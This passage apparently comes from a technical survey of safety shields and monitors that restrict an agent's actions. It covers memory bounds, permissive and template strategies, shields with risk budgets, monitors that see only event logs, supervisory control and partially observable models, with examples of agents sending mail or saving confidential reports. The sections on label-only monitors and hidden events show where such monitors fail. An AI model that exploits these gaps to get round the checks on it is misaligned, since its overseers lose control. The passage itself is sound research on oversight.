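A shield with too little memory to allow all 100 tool calls can still enforce the limit by allowing fewer. Suppose the agent always chooses between making a call and doing nothing at the same arena state. A shield with *m* memory states, where *m* is at most 101, can then allow at most *m* − 1 calls. If it allowed *m* calls, two of the *m* + 1 memory states before, between and after the calls would be the same, and the agent could break the limit by repeating the calls between them forever. One memory state allows no calls, 11 allow up to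 10, and 101 allow all 100.

If approvals accumulate, a shield can count them up to a limit, say 1,000, and ignore any beyond it. It never permits a forbidden *send*, but after a long run of approvals it may refuse some *send* actions that the rule allows.

In practice, there is little reason to restrict the agent's actions further just to use fewer memory states. Storing one of 101 states takes only seven bits, although the table of allowed actions grows with the number of states.

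### Early experiments and a current toolkit

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four simulated tasks in 2017. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid walls and another moving agent. The shields for these grids took 2 and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, the penalty for violations. In the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it could rank three actions and received no penalty for choices the shield corrected.

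The other tasks used a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, where the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations and did not change the agent's performance. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

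These experiments show that computing a shield can take little computation when the model is small. They are weaker evidence that a suitable model will be available, because the shields had accurate information about the environment. The grid shields used exact models. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model.

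Models are still a main obstacle in current work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields and connects them to standard training software. For every state and action, TempestPy computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above the user's threshold. If no action is below the threshold, it allows only the least risky ones. The shield in the outbox example would need a similar fallback if a run started with a message waiting and a record already open.

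In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a goal in a grid without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shield allowed no risk, even if the adversary made the worst possible moves, so it corresponds to the construction above. In results averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and the number of times it was caught rose throughout training.

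In a second test, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile tilted. Agents shielded with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had few violations and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but it kept falling into the lava, so its rewards did not show that it had become safe.

TempestPy normally requires the user to supply a model in a specialised language and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The grids in these tests come from an accompanying collection, MiniGridSafe, which generates the model automatically from the definition of the environment. The model therefore matches the environment by construction, and the user doesn't need a translation function. An agent with access to a company's mail and records has no such definition, so someone has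 to write the model and the translation function by hand. The current version of TempestPy also lists every state of the model, which limits it to small state spaces.

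## Liveness rules and rules that tolerate some risk

The shields in the previous section keep a run inside the winning region, which is enough to satisfy a safety specification but not a liveness specification. For example, if an *approve* must eventually follow every *read*, an agent can stay in the winning region forever after a *read*, always able to obtain an approval but never obtaining one. The Büchi–Landweber theorem covers liveness, so a finite-memory winning strategy exists wherever any winning strategy does. But the theorem does not guarantee that a shield can enforce the rule while leaving the agent as much freedom as a safety shield would, even if the shield always sees the current state.

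### Postponing an approval

Suppose the authorised person answers every request with an immediate *approve*. After a *read*, the agent repeatedly chooses at the same arena state between asking for approval and doing other work. For any number *n*, a shield can enforce the rule by letting the agent do other work *n* times and then allowing only the request.

None of these shields is maximally permissive, and no correct shield can be. However long the agent has postponed the request, it can still make it later, so a maximally permissive shield would have to allow other work at every step, and would therefore also allow an agent that never makes the request.

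Merging correct shields can also fail for liveness rules, although it always works for safety rules. Suppose one shield allows other work only at odd-numbered steps and another only at even-numbered steps. Under either shield alone, the agent can postpone its request at most once. The merged shield allows whatever either shield allows, so the agent can postpone its request forever.

Memory limits how long a shield can let the agent wait. With *m* memory states, a shield can allow at most *m* − 1 postponements in a row. Tolerating 100 consecutive postponements therefore takes at least 101 states, although a strategy that always asks immediately needs only one.

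*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that the same problem arises in every game that is not essentially a safety game. Suppose some infinite play stays in the winning region but violates the specification. For each finite prefix of this play, some winning strategy follows the play that far and then switches to moves that win. A strategy that allowed everything winning strategies allow would therefore allow every prefix, and so the whole losing play. A most permissive winning strategy can exist only if every play that stays in the winning region satisfies the specification.

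### Permissive strategies for parity games

As a substitute, Bernet and colleagues call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every play that some memoryless winning strategy allows. In their example, the controller moves between three states, *A*, *B* and *C*, and must visit *B* only finitely often. *A* leads to *B* or *C*, *B* leads to *C*, and *C* leads back to *A* or to itself. One memoryless winning strategy allows every move except *A* to *B*, and another allows every move except *C* to *A*. A strategy that allows the plays of both needs memory, because allowing every move at all times would let the play visit *B* infinitely often. It could allow the move from *A* to *B* only if the play has not visited *B* before. Allowing that move up to five times, or any larger fixed number, would also be correct and more permissive.

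The general construction turns a parity game into a safety game. Each odd priority gets a counter for the visits to states with that priority since the last visit to a state with a higher one. The counter's limit is the number of states with that priority. If a play exceeded the limit, it would have visited one of those states twice with no higher priority in between. No memoryless winning strategy allows this, since the environment could make the play repeat that loop forever. When a counter exceeds its limit, it carries into the counter for the next higher odd priority, like a digit in a number, so the permissive strategy only has to keep the highest counter from overflowing.

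A counter for one odd priority on ten states has 11 values, and the counters for three odd priorities on ten states each have 11³ = 1,331 joint values. The size of this memory depends on the arena as well as the specification, so a developer who gives the agent a new tool may have to enlarge the counters. Bernet and colleagues note that no fixed size is enough for permissive strategies in all arenas.

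For a liveness rule, the construction amounts to a deadline, which can be strict. The approval example has only one waiting state, so the only memoryless winning strategy is to ask immediately. A strategy that is permissive in this sense may therefore allow no postponement.

### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid fixed deadlines by placing conditions on the whole infinite play. Their strategy templates use three kinds of condition on the controller's moves:

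- Unsafe moves, which the controller must never take.
- Co-live moves, which it may take only finitely often.
- Live groups, which are sets of moves. If the play visits the starting states of a group infinitely often, the controller must take moves from that group infinitely often.

Every strategy that meets the conditions wins from the winning region. In the approval example, the request is a live group by itself. The template then covers the shields described above for every *n*, and also strategies that wait longer after each new *read*.

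Templates still leave out some winning strategies. One example from Anand et al. can be restated with an agent that must ensure backups keep happening. The agent can make each backup itself or leave it to a coworker, who may or may not do it. One winning strategy is to leave every backup to the coworker and step in only when the coworker has failed. If the coworker never fails, the agent never makes a backup itself. The template excludes this strategy because it requires the agent to make backups itself infinitely often.

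Computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than solving the parity game with Zielonka's algorithm. To get a strategy from the template, the controller ignores the unsafe and co-live moves and cycles through the remaining ones at each state. This always works because the computed template leaves at least one usable move at every state, and at least one usable live move wherever a live group applies.

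A designer can also combine the templates for several rules, which is hard with the deadlines above. Two rules can conflict, for example if one requires a move infinitely often and the other allows it only finitely often. The algorithm then requires the play to leave the affected states for good and computes the templates again. This can miss part of the winning region, but in tests by Anand and colleagues on 1,400 benchmark games, the algorithm found the whole region.

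### A shield with counters

A template constrains only the infinite run, whereas a shield has to act at every step. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, bridge the gap for agents that choose their actions at random. At each step, their shield takes the agent's probabilities as weights and adjusts them:

1. Unsafe actions get weight 0.
2. Each co-live action loses γ times the number of times the run has already used it.
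3. Each action in a live group gains γ times the number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last used the group.
4. The shield replaces negative weights with 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose weight is at most θ and rescales again.

The enforcement parameter γ determines how quickly the shield lowers the probability of unwanted actions. The shield guarantees enforcement by removing actions whose probability falls below the threshold θ, because otherwise an unwanted action could keep a small positive probability forever. If θ is less than 1 divided by the number of actions, at least one action always remains.

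Suppose the agent asks for approval with probability 0.01 at each visit to the waiting state, γ is 0.1 and θ is 0.05. On the first visit, the shield removes the request because its weight is below the threshold θ. On the second visit, the counter is 1 and the probability of asking is 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. When the counter reaches 10, the probability is 1.01/2, or about one half. When it reaches 188, the weight of other work has fallen to 0.99/19.8 = 0.05, so the shield removes other work and the agent has to ask. The agent usually asks much sooner, within five visits in 60% of cases and within eleven in nearly 99%.

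For the general bound, let *p* be the agent's original probability for an action outside the live group, and let *k* be the counter. At least one live action has gained γ*k*, so after rescaling, the weight of the outside action is at most

*p*/(*p* + γ*k*) ≤ 1/(1 + γ*k*).

This is no more than θ once *k* reaches (1/θ − 1)/γ, rounded up. The agent must then use the live group, which resets the counter. Anand and colleagues prove the same bound. The bound holds when no state belongs to two live groups, as in a template computed from a single parity condition. After 1/γ uses of a co-live action, the shield subtracts at least 1 from the action's weight, so the agent can't choose it again.

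| γ | θ | Highest live-group count | Bits to store it | Most uses of one co-live action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 190 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,900 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9,900 | 14 | 100 |

Weaker interference therefore needs more memory. Lowering γ from 0.1 to 0.01 lets the agent wait until the thirteenth visit in a typical case instead of the fifth, but the counter has to go ten times as high. Ten live groups with a highest count of 190 still need only 80 bits of storage, although their counters together have more than 10²² memory states. Anyone analysing the shield as an explicit automaton would have to deal with all of those states.

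Users may change γ during a run, so the counters have a fixed limit, and the memory is finite, only if γ has a fixed minimum. The counters also record visits to particular states and uses of particular actions, so a stream of labels may not be enough to update them.

### What the counters guarantee

Every shielded run that starts in the winning region satisfies the specification with certainty if the designer treats chance as an opponent when computing the template, and with probability 1 otherwise. Anand and colleagues also show that the shield's interference can be made small. For any fixed length and any tolerance ε, if γ and θ are small enough, the shield lowers the probability of each history of that length by less than ε, as long as the history can still lead to an acceptable run. For rules about visiting a goal infinitely often, small enough γ and θ also keep the agent's average reward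 within ε of the original, provided that every state is winning and the agent can get from any state to any other.

The guarantee of eventual success can be very weak in practice. Suppose a goal is three stages away and each stage has its own live group with a highest count of 190. The agent may need 191 visits to a stage before it moves on, and it may fall back after each advance. In the worst case, it visits the first stage 191³ times, or about seven million, before it reaches the goal.

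Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee with probability 1 adds nothing for some agents. If an agent can get from any state to any other and gives every action a positive probability that does not shrink over time, it already visits every goal infinitely often with probability 1. For such agents, the practical benefit of the shield is more frequent visits.

They measured this on FactoryBot, a set of simulated robots on grids between 5 by 5 and 13 by 13. Each robot had learned to maximise its average reward, and the added rule required it to keep returning to a marked region. The rewards were far from this region in 189 of the 383 grids and close to it in the other 194. The robots ran for 100,000 steps on each grid, either with the shield or with a simple alternative that gives every action a little extra probability.

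At similar average rewards, the shielded robots visited the region much more often. The alternative could not raise the frequency above a very low level, because its robots wandered around the whole grid. Raising γ produced more visits and lower rewards, with a steeper trade-off when the rewards were far from the region. The results show that γ works as a control. Anand and colleagues could not compare the shield with other published ones because they could not obtain the tools.

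They also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent a crash but cannot make the lander go to the pad, so they added a liveness rule over a grid that approximates the lander's continuous positions.

### Rules that allow some risk

In many environments, every useful action carries a small chance of failure, so a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk may block most useful actions. A designer might instead require that the probability of ever breaking the rule be at most 5%. This limit depends on the probabilities of many possible runs, so no set of acceptable label sequences can express it. The theorems about omega-regular specifications therefore do not establish how much memory a shield needs to enforce it.

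Checking each action separately against the same risk limit can let the total risk exceed that limit. Heck and colleagues describe a process with three stages, the last of which has an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two stages, the agent can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 10% risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19% with one shortcut and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% with both. If the limit is 20%, a shield that checks only whether an action would be acceptable if the agent behaved safely afterwards, as TempestPy does, permits the shortcut at both stages. A correct shield has to record whether the agent has already taken a shortcut.

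However, memory does not solve every such problem. In another of their examples, the agent enters a left or a right room with probability 0.5 each. In each room, it can take a safe action or a harmful one that is certain to break the rule. The limit on total risk is 0.5.

An agent that takes the harmful action only in the left room has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it complies, as does an agent that takes it only in the right room. A shield that never interferes with compliant agents must therefore allow the action in both rooms. But then it also allows an agent that takes the action whichever room it is in, and that agent's risk is 1. So no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some compliant agent.

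Remembering the entire history would not help the shield in the left room, because the total risk depends on the agent's behavior in both rooms, and the history doesn't show what the agent would have done in the right room. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a first step in which the run may end immediately, with either a good or a bad outcome.

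They then study shields with weaker guarantees. The optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It never interferes with a compliant agent, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit, and in the example it allows both harmful actions. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst possible behaviour in those situations. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the example it blocks both harmful actions, even when the agent is compliant.

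Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these. They stay within the limit but would exceed it if they allowed any additional agent. In the example, a saturated shield might allow the harmful action only in the left room or only in the right room. It might also divide the risk by letting the agent choose the harmful action with probability up to *r* in the left room and up to 1 − *r* in the right room. Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many, and none allows everything the others do.

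To get close to such a shield in practice, they start with one that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's choices and add each one if even the worst agent allowed by the enlarged shield would stay within the limit. The order matters, because an early, unimportant choice can use up risk that a later one would have needed. They can also build the shield while the agent is running, but they update it only between runs. If a run could change its own shield, a run that visited the left room would add the harmful action there, and a run that visited the right room would add the harmful action in that room. Each change would look acceptable in its own run, but the agent's overall risk would be 1.

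Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models with up to 87,000 states. In one, a delivery drone can crash into other drones. The results below are for an agent that pursues its reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of a crash.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 1 |
| Only the safest actions | 0.000 | 0.207 |
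| Fixed limit on each step | 0.240 | about 1 |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 0.656 |
| Built between runs | 0.160 | 0.538 |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 0.239 |

Here, the shield built from a log allowed nearly three times as many of the agent's actions with memory as without it. But in a model of a battery-powered device, a memoryless shield sometimes allowed more actions, because each choice it learned applied to every history that led to the same state. In that model, the shield with a fixed limit on each step gave the greedy agent no protection. The agent broke the rule with probability 0.479 even when the limit was 0.01.

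The shields with memory used up to 432 megabytes more than the simulator alone, while a shield that allows only the safest actions added at most 10.5 megabytes. The shields with memory still answered at least 700 queries per second. All of these figures depend on knowing the transition probabilities exactly.

### Risk budgets

The impossibility proof assumes the shield has no information about the agent's plans for the other room. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the agent to provide that information. Their monitor state is a pair (*q*, *y*), where *q* is a state of the bad-prefix automaton and *y* is a risk budget, a number between 0 and 1 that limits the probability of a violation from then on.

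Before each step, the agent proposes an action, or a random choice among several, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected next budget is at most the current budget, *y*. Each state's budget must be at least the smallest violation probability that the agent can achieve from that state, and must be 1 if the rule is already broken there. Since the expected budget never grows, the probability of a violation never exceeds the initial budget.

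In the example with two rooms, the initial budget is 0.5. An agent that plans to do harm only in the left room assigns 1 to that room and 0 to the other, for an average of 0.5, and an agent that plans to do harm only in the right room does the reverse. The shield allows both plans because each stays within the limit. It would refuse an agent that wants to do harm in both rooms, since that agent would need to assign 1 to each. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it is about shields that see only the agent's choices along the current run. The disadvantage is that an ordinary agent doesn't produce budgets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues train theirs with the shield in place and use a heuristic to assign the budgets.

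A budget can be any real number between 0 and 1, so the monitor has infinitely many states and its memory is not finite in the sense of the Büchi–Landweber theorem. It needs this memory to allow all compliant behaviour. Some optimal compliant policy needs much less if the environment is finite, its probabilities are known and the total reward meets standard conditions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the agent can then choose at random at the start between at most two fixed policies, each of which uses only the automaton state as memory.

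Rounding limits the budget to finitely many values. Suppose a stored budget must be either a multiple of 1/*N* or the smallest achievable violation probability for the current state, which the shield can look up. After each step, the shield rounds the assigned budget down to the nearest permitted value. This can only lower the expected risk, and it always leaves the agent at least the minimum it needs. Each automaton state then has at most *N* + 2 possible budget values. With *N* = 1,000 and the two unviolated states of the running rule, the monitor needs at most 2,004 memory states.

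Coarse rounding can waste most of the budget. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the agent can repeatedly choose between an action with a 0.01% risk and doing nothing, which has no risk. With exact budgets it can take the risky action 512 times, since 0.9999⁵¹² is just above 0.95. With *N* = 1,000, each use lowers the budget by a full step of 0.1%, so the agent can take the action only 50 times. With *N* = 1,000,000, it can do so more than 500 times, and the budget fits in 20 bits. Finite memory is therefore a minor obstacle in practice, provided the shield always rounds down. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to the nearest value, which could let the budget gradually increase.

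Knowing the probabilities is harder. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate each one from samples and replace it with an interval that probably contains the true value. The shield then checks the expected budget against the worst probabilities in those intervals. If every interval contains the true value, the agent keeps to the limit. In the experiments, the confidence level for all the intervals together was 95%, so the guarantee allows a 5% chance that at least one of them misses the true value.

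The method needs a finite model of everything relevant to safety, and samples for every state and action in it. It also requires knowing which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability that a possible transition can have, because no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The proof that the shield reduces the agent's reward only slightly also assumes that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires, and that the history in the finite model determines the history of the real environment.

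The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The shields based on intervals met the required safety level whenever they could be built. With few samples the intervals were wide, and in a slippery version of Pacman no shield could meet the limit until the team collected more data. As the number of samples increased, the agents' rewards approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities. Agents under a shield that used single estimates instead of intervals often earned high rewards, but frequently missed the safety level with few or moderate numbers of samples.

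Each configuration had three training runs, each evaluated on 15 episodes. Even 45 episodes without a violation would rule out only risks above about 6% per episode, with 95% confidence. For stricter limits, the evidence that the shield works is mainly the proof, which depends on assumptions about the model.

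## Monitors that see the labels but not the state

Every shield described so far reads the current state of the environment before deciding what to allow. Many monitors cannot do this, because they receive only an event log. A label-only monitor can lose a game that a chromatic strategy wins with a single memory state, because the chromatic strategy still reads the state when it chooses a move.

### Two folders

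Suppose an agent must save a confidential report in one of two shared folders, left or right. Just before the save, an administrator makes one folder public, and the log labels the change *other* whichever folder it is. If the agent saves the report in the public folder, the next label is *leak*. Otherwise, every later label is *other*. The specification is that *leak* never occurs. The monitor chooses which saves to allow, and it must allow at least one.

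A controller that sees the state wins without memory by allowing only the private folder. A label-only monitor cannot win, even if it remembers the whole log, because the log contains a single *other* in both cases. The monitor therefore makes the same decision in both, and whichever folder it allows may be the public one.

The quick argument from finite-memory strategies to label-only monitors therefore fails even for a safety specification with two hidden possibilities and no probabilities.

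If the agent also has a third option, *wait*, which changes nothing, the label-only monitor can win again, but only by blocking both saves forever, so the agent never saves anything. If the monitor ever allows either save, the report leaks in at least one case. A shield that sees the state gives the same guarantee by blocking only one save, which lets the agent finish its task.

### Tracking the possible states

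Game theorists call this a game with imperfect information. John Reif showed in the 1980s how to solve such games for safety specifications, and Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, extended the method to all omega-regular ones. The monitor keeps a list of every state the environment could be in, given the labels so far. If the list is *S* and the next label is *c*, the new list is

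*S*′ = {*s*′ : the monitor allowed a move with label *c* from some *s* in *S* to *s*′}.

The monitor also runs the specification's parity automaton, and the labels determine the automaton's state *q*. The pairs (*S*, *q*) are the states of a new game with complete information. In this game the monitor decides what to allow, and the environment picks any label that is possible from at least one state in *S*. The monitor can guarantee the specification from labels alone exactly when it wins this game.

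The simple direction is that a strategy that wins the new game also wins in the real arena, because the real state is always in *S* and both games produce the same labels.

For the other direction, suppose a label-only strategy wins in the real arena but loses the new game. Then some infinite label sequence violates the specification although *S* never becomes empty. Every state in each list has a predecessor in the list before it, so some real play produces each finite prefix of the sequence. Because the arena is finite, König's lemma (an infinite tree with finite branching has an infinite path) gives an infinite real play with the same labels. That play violates the specification, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy wins in the real arena.

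In the folder example, the first *other* produces the list {left public, right public}. If the monitor allows the left save, the next label can be *leak* or *other*, and the environment picks *leak*. The same happens with the right save, so the monitor loses from this list, although it would win from either state alone. If *wait* is available, the monitor wins by allowing it, which leaves the list unchanged.

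The proof requires the labels to determine whether a run is acceptable, which they do for any specification about label sequences. If acceptability depends on something the labels do not record, such as the content of a message, Chatterjee and colleagues note that this construction no longer works and that the known replacements are more complicated.

### The outbox seen through its labels

The outbox example shows what we lose by using a label-only monitor when the agent has ordinary work to do. The moves are the same as for the earlier shield, except that the agent can take any harmless action instead of doing nothing. The log records both harmless actions and queued messages as *other*. Because the agent and the environment take turns, the monitor can distinguish the timer's *send* from the agent's.

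The outbox starts empty. After the agent's first *other*, it may be empty or waiting. A *send* by the timer shows that it is empty again. Solving the game on lists gives this table:

| Possible outbox states and rule status | *read* | *send* | *other* |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, *clean* | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| empty, *tainted* | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| empty or waiting, *clean* | blocked | allowed | allowed |

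When the monitor blocks an action, the action has no effect, so the monitor can treat the outbox as unchanged. The three rows differ, so the monitor needs three memory states to allow as much as possible, while a shield that sees the outbox needs two.

This difference greatly understates the loss of useful behaviour. After a *read*, the monitor must block every *other*, even a weather lookup, until an approval arrives, because any of them could be a queued message. The bottom row is worse. If an agent with an empty outbox looks up the weather before reading anything, the monitor blocks all reads because it can no longer rule out a waiting message. Only a dispatch by the timer would lift the block, and the timer has nothing to dispatch, so the agent would have to queue a message it does not need and wait for the timer to send it.

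Giving queued messages their own label solves the problem. The labels then determine whether the outbox is empty, so every list has one member and the label-only monitor can make the same decisions as the shield that sees the state. Adding this label helps far more here than adding any amount of memory.

### What remains of the Büchi–Landweber theorem

Finite memory is still enough whenever a label-only monitor can win with certainty. The game on pairs (*S*, *q*) is a finite parity game, so the monitor needs to store only the current pair. With *n* arena states and *m* automaton states, there are at most (2ⁿ − 1)*m* pairs. For 20 arena states and a three-state automaton, the maximum is 3,145,725 pairs, so 22 bits are enough to store the current one.

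In the worst case, the controller needs exponential memory. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) prove this in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* with an environment that enters one of *n* loops, whose lengths are the first *n* prime numbers. The controller can't see which loop was entered, because all positions in the loops look the same. It can choose a number from 1 to *n* or a special action, #. At the last position of loop *i*, the number *i* is fatal and # is safe. At every other position, # is fatal and all the numbers are safe.

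The controller can survive by counting steps. As long as at least one loop would not be at its last position, it chooses that loop's number. When the step count reaches the product of all the lengths, every loop would be at its last position, so # is the only safe choice. Ten loops have 129 positions in total, but the product of their lengths is 6,469,693,230. The controller needs at least that many memory states, whereas a controller that sees its position needs no memory. Each step also has a chance of returning to the start, which Chatterjee and colleagues use to show that random choices do not reduce the memory needed.

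For every *n*, the specification is to never reach the bad state. If the controller sees the state, one memory structure is enough to enforce this in every arena. If it sees only labels, no finite structure is enough for every arena, because some arena will have loops too large for that structure to track. A team that adds a tool to its agent may therefore have to rebuild the monitor's memory as well as its decision table.

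Imperfect information also makes the computation harder. Deciding whether the controller can force a visit to a target takes polynomial time with complete information but is EXPTIME-complete with imperfect information, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Chatterjee and colleagues' 2007 algorithm reduces the work in practice by storing only the largest winning lists, since a monitor that can win from a list can also win from any shorter list contained in it. In the folder example without *wait*, the largest winning lists before the save are {left public} and {right public}.

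Determinacy also fails, so there may be no winning strategy for either side. In the folder game, the label-only monitor cannot guarantee success, but no fixed plan by the administrator defeats every monitor. If the plan is to make the left-hand folder public, a monitor that allows only the right-hand folder succeeds. The environment wins the game on lists, however, because there it can in effect decide which folder was public after the monitor has chosen. When the monitor loses, a designer may therefore lack the single attack against every monitor that the original theorem would provide. Chatterjee and colleagues show that for each losing monitor there is still an attack that defeats it, and that this attack needs to depend only on the current state, the latest action and the number of steps so far.

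A monitor that chooses a folder at random avoids the leak half the time if the administrator cannot predict the choice. If wrong guesses were harmless and the agent could keep trying, random guessing would eventually succeed with probability 1, while a deterministic monitor could keep guessing wrong. For safety specifications, if no monitor can guarantee success with certainty, random choice cannot achieve it with probability 1 either, because a single mistake cannot be undone.

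### Controllable and observable rules

Supervisory control theory reached a matching result from another direction. As before, a supervisor enforces a set *K* of finite event sequences, and *K* must be controllable, so that no unstoppable event leads out of it. Hidden events add a second condition, observability, which comes from Lin and Wonham. In the form used in *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019), it amounts to this:

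Suppose *s* and *s*′ are sequences in *K* that look the same to the supervisor, and *e* is an event it can stop. If *se* is in *K* and *s*′*e* can occur, then *s*′*e* must be in *K* too.

Tong and Cai (2026) recount in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* that a supervisor producing exactly the behaviour *K* exists if and only if *K* is controllable and observable.

In the folder example, the administrator's two possible changes can be modelled as events that leave no trace in the log, with *K* as the set of all sequences in which the agent does not save to the public folder. *K* is controllable because the supervisor can block every save that would take a sequence outside it. It is not observable, because the sequences "right made public" and "left made public" look the same to the supervisor, but saving to the left folder is acceptable only after the first.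 No supervisor can therefore enforce *K*. The smaller set of sequences with no saves is both controllable and observable, and a supervisor can enforce it by blocking saves to both folders. This works even without a *wait* action, because the theorem allows the supervisor to halt the system.

If *K* is controllable but not observable, it may have no largest part that is both for a designer to enforce. Suppose the agent can open a cached copy of a private record without leaving a log entry, and the rule forbids sending anything afterwards. The monitor can disable either the cache or sending, but neither choice allows everything the other does. If it allowed both, the agent could open the copy and then send something, and the log would not show that the copy had been opened. The earlier proof that each safety specification has a single maximally permissive shield therefore depends on the shield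 seeing every action it allows.

*Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (2009) restores a largest solution by requiring the supervisor to see every event it can stop. A monitor that all tool calls pass through can meet this requirement for those calls if the labeller gives different calls different labels. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) instead uses relative observability, a stricter form of observability that compares sequences in a fixed set larger than *K*. There is always a largest controllable subset of *K* that meets it. That subset may be smaller than necessary, but a designer can compute it without choosing between incompatible solutions.

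Some shields replace an action instead of blocking it, which forces another event. Tong and Cai worked out the corresponding condition for supervisors that can only force events. For each observed history, there must be one set of forced events that prevents every forbidden event and no acceptable one in all the real histories that look the same. Here too, there is generally no single most permissive supervisor.

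### Hidden states and chance

So far we have assumed worst-case behavior from the environment. If the environment instead moves at random with known probabilities, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller receives signals that may not reveal the state. A designer might then accept a monitor that satisfies the specification with probability 1. Some problems that were unwinnable become winnable under this weaker requirement, but winning them can require infinite memory.

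An example in *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) can be restated with an agent that repeatedly publishes reports. Before each publication, a redaction program runs in the background. It finishes at each step with probability one half, but the log does not show when. Publishing before it finishes causes a leak. The specification requires infinitely many safe publications and only finitely many leaks.

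The monitor can succeed by waiting one step before the first publication, two before the second, and *n* before the *n*-th. The *n*-th publication then leaks with probability 1/2ⁿ. The expected number of leaks is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so with probability 1 only finitely many occur. But this requires counting to larger and larger numbers, which a monitor with finite memory cannot do. Its probability of a leak cannot keep falling towards zero, so leaks go on forever. In practice this hardly matters, since a monitor that always waits 30 steps leaks about once in a billion publications.

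Because a strategy may need infinite memory, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every omega-regular specification, whether some strategy satisfies the specification with probability 1. The problem is undecidable even for specifications that require some event to happen only finitely often. It is decidable, and EXPTIME-complete, for safety specifications and for those that require an event to happen infinitely often.

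A real monitor has finite memory, so a designer needs to know only whether some finite-memory strategy satisfies the specification with probability 1. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that this question is decidable and EXPTIME-complete for omega-regular specifications. If such a strategy exists, there is one with at most 2^(3*dn*) memory states, where *n* is the number of states in the decision process and *d* is the number of priorities. For ten states and three priorities, 90 bits of storage are enough.

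Those bits may have to hold more than a list of possible states. In one of their examples, the hidden state moves among two safe pairs and two forbidden states. The controller stays in the first pair by playing *a* in one of its states and *b* in the other, and the second pair requires the opposite order. A wrong action leads to a forbidden state, and the system then moves to a randomly chosen pair. Every state is always possible, so the list never changes. A strategy that looks only at the list must therefore always play *a*, always play *b* or always use the same random mixture, and it never stops visiting forbidden states. After each mistake, a strategy that alternates between *a* and *b* has an even chance of entering the pair that matches its order, and from then on it makes no more mistakes. This strategy needs only one extra bit, to record the last action.

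If a rule sets a risk limit, such as requiring an omega-regular specification to hold with 95% probability, it is undecidable for POMDPs whether some strategy can satisfy the rule, even if the strategy must have finite memory. The shields with risk budgets in the previous section avoided this problem because they could see the state.

The problem becomes decidable again if the environment sometimes reveals its state. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. A list of possible states is then enough for every omega-regular specification that must hold with probability 1. Learning the state infinitely often is a weaker condition, and the redaction example shows that it is not enough. Each publication in that example starts a new round from a known state.

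*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) showed that strongly revealing models also allow an algorithm to approximate the highest achievable probability in exponential time. A system that occasionally logs its full state at random would come close to this model, but a snapshot must be possible after every transition, and the theorem puts no useful limit on how long a monitor may wait for one.

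For models that never reveal their state, Belly and colleagues also suggest a test that involves adding a small chance of a revealing signal to every transition and solving the new model. If no strategy succeeds with probability 1 in the new model, none does in the original, because extra information cannot hurt the controller.

Sometimes the only hidden fact stays fixed for the whole run, such as which of several configurations a customer uses. The designer then has a finite list of candidate Markov decision processes. Deciding whether a strategy can satisfy an omega-regular specification with probability 1 takes polynomial time for two candidates and is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number, according to results summarised in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025).

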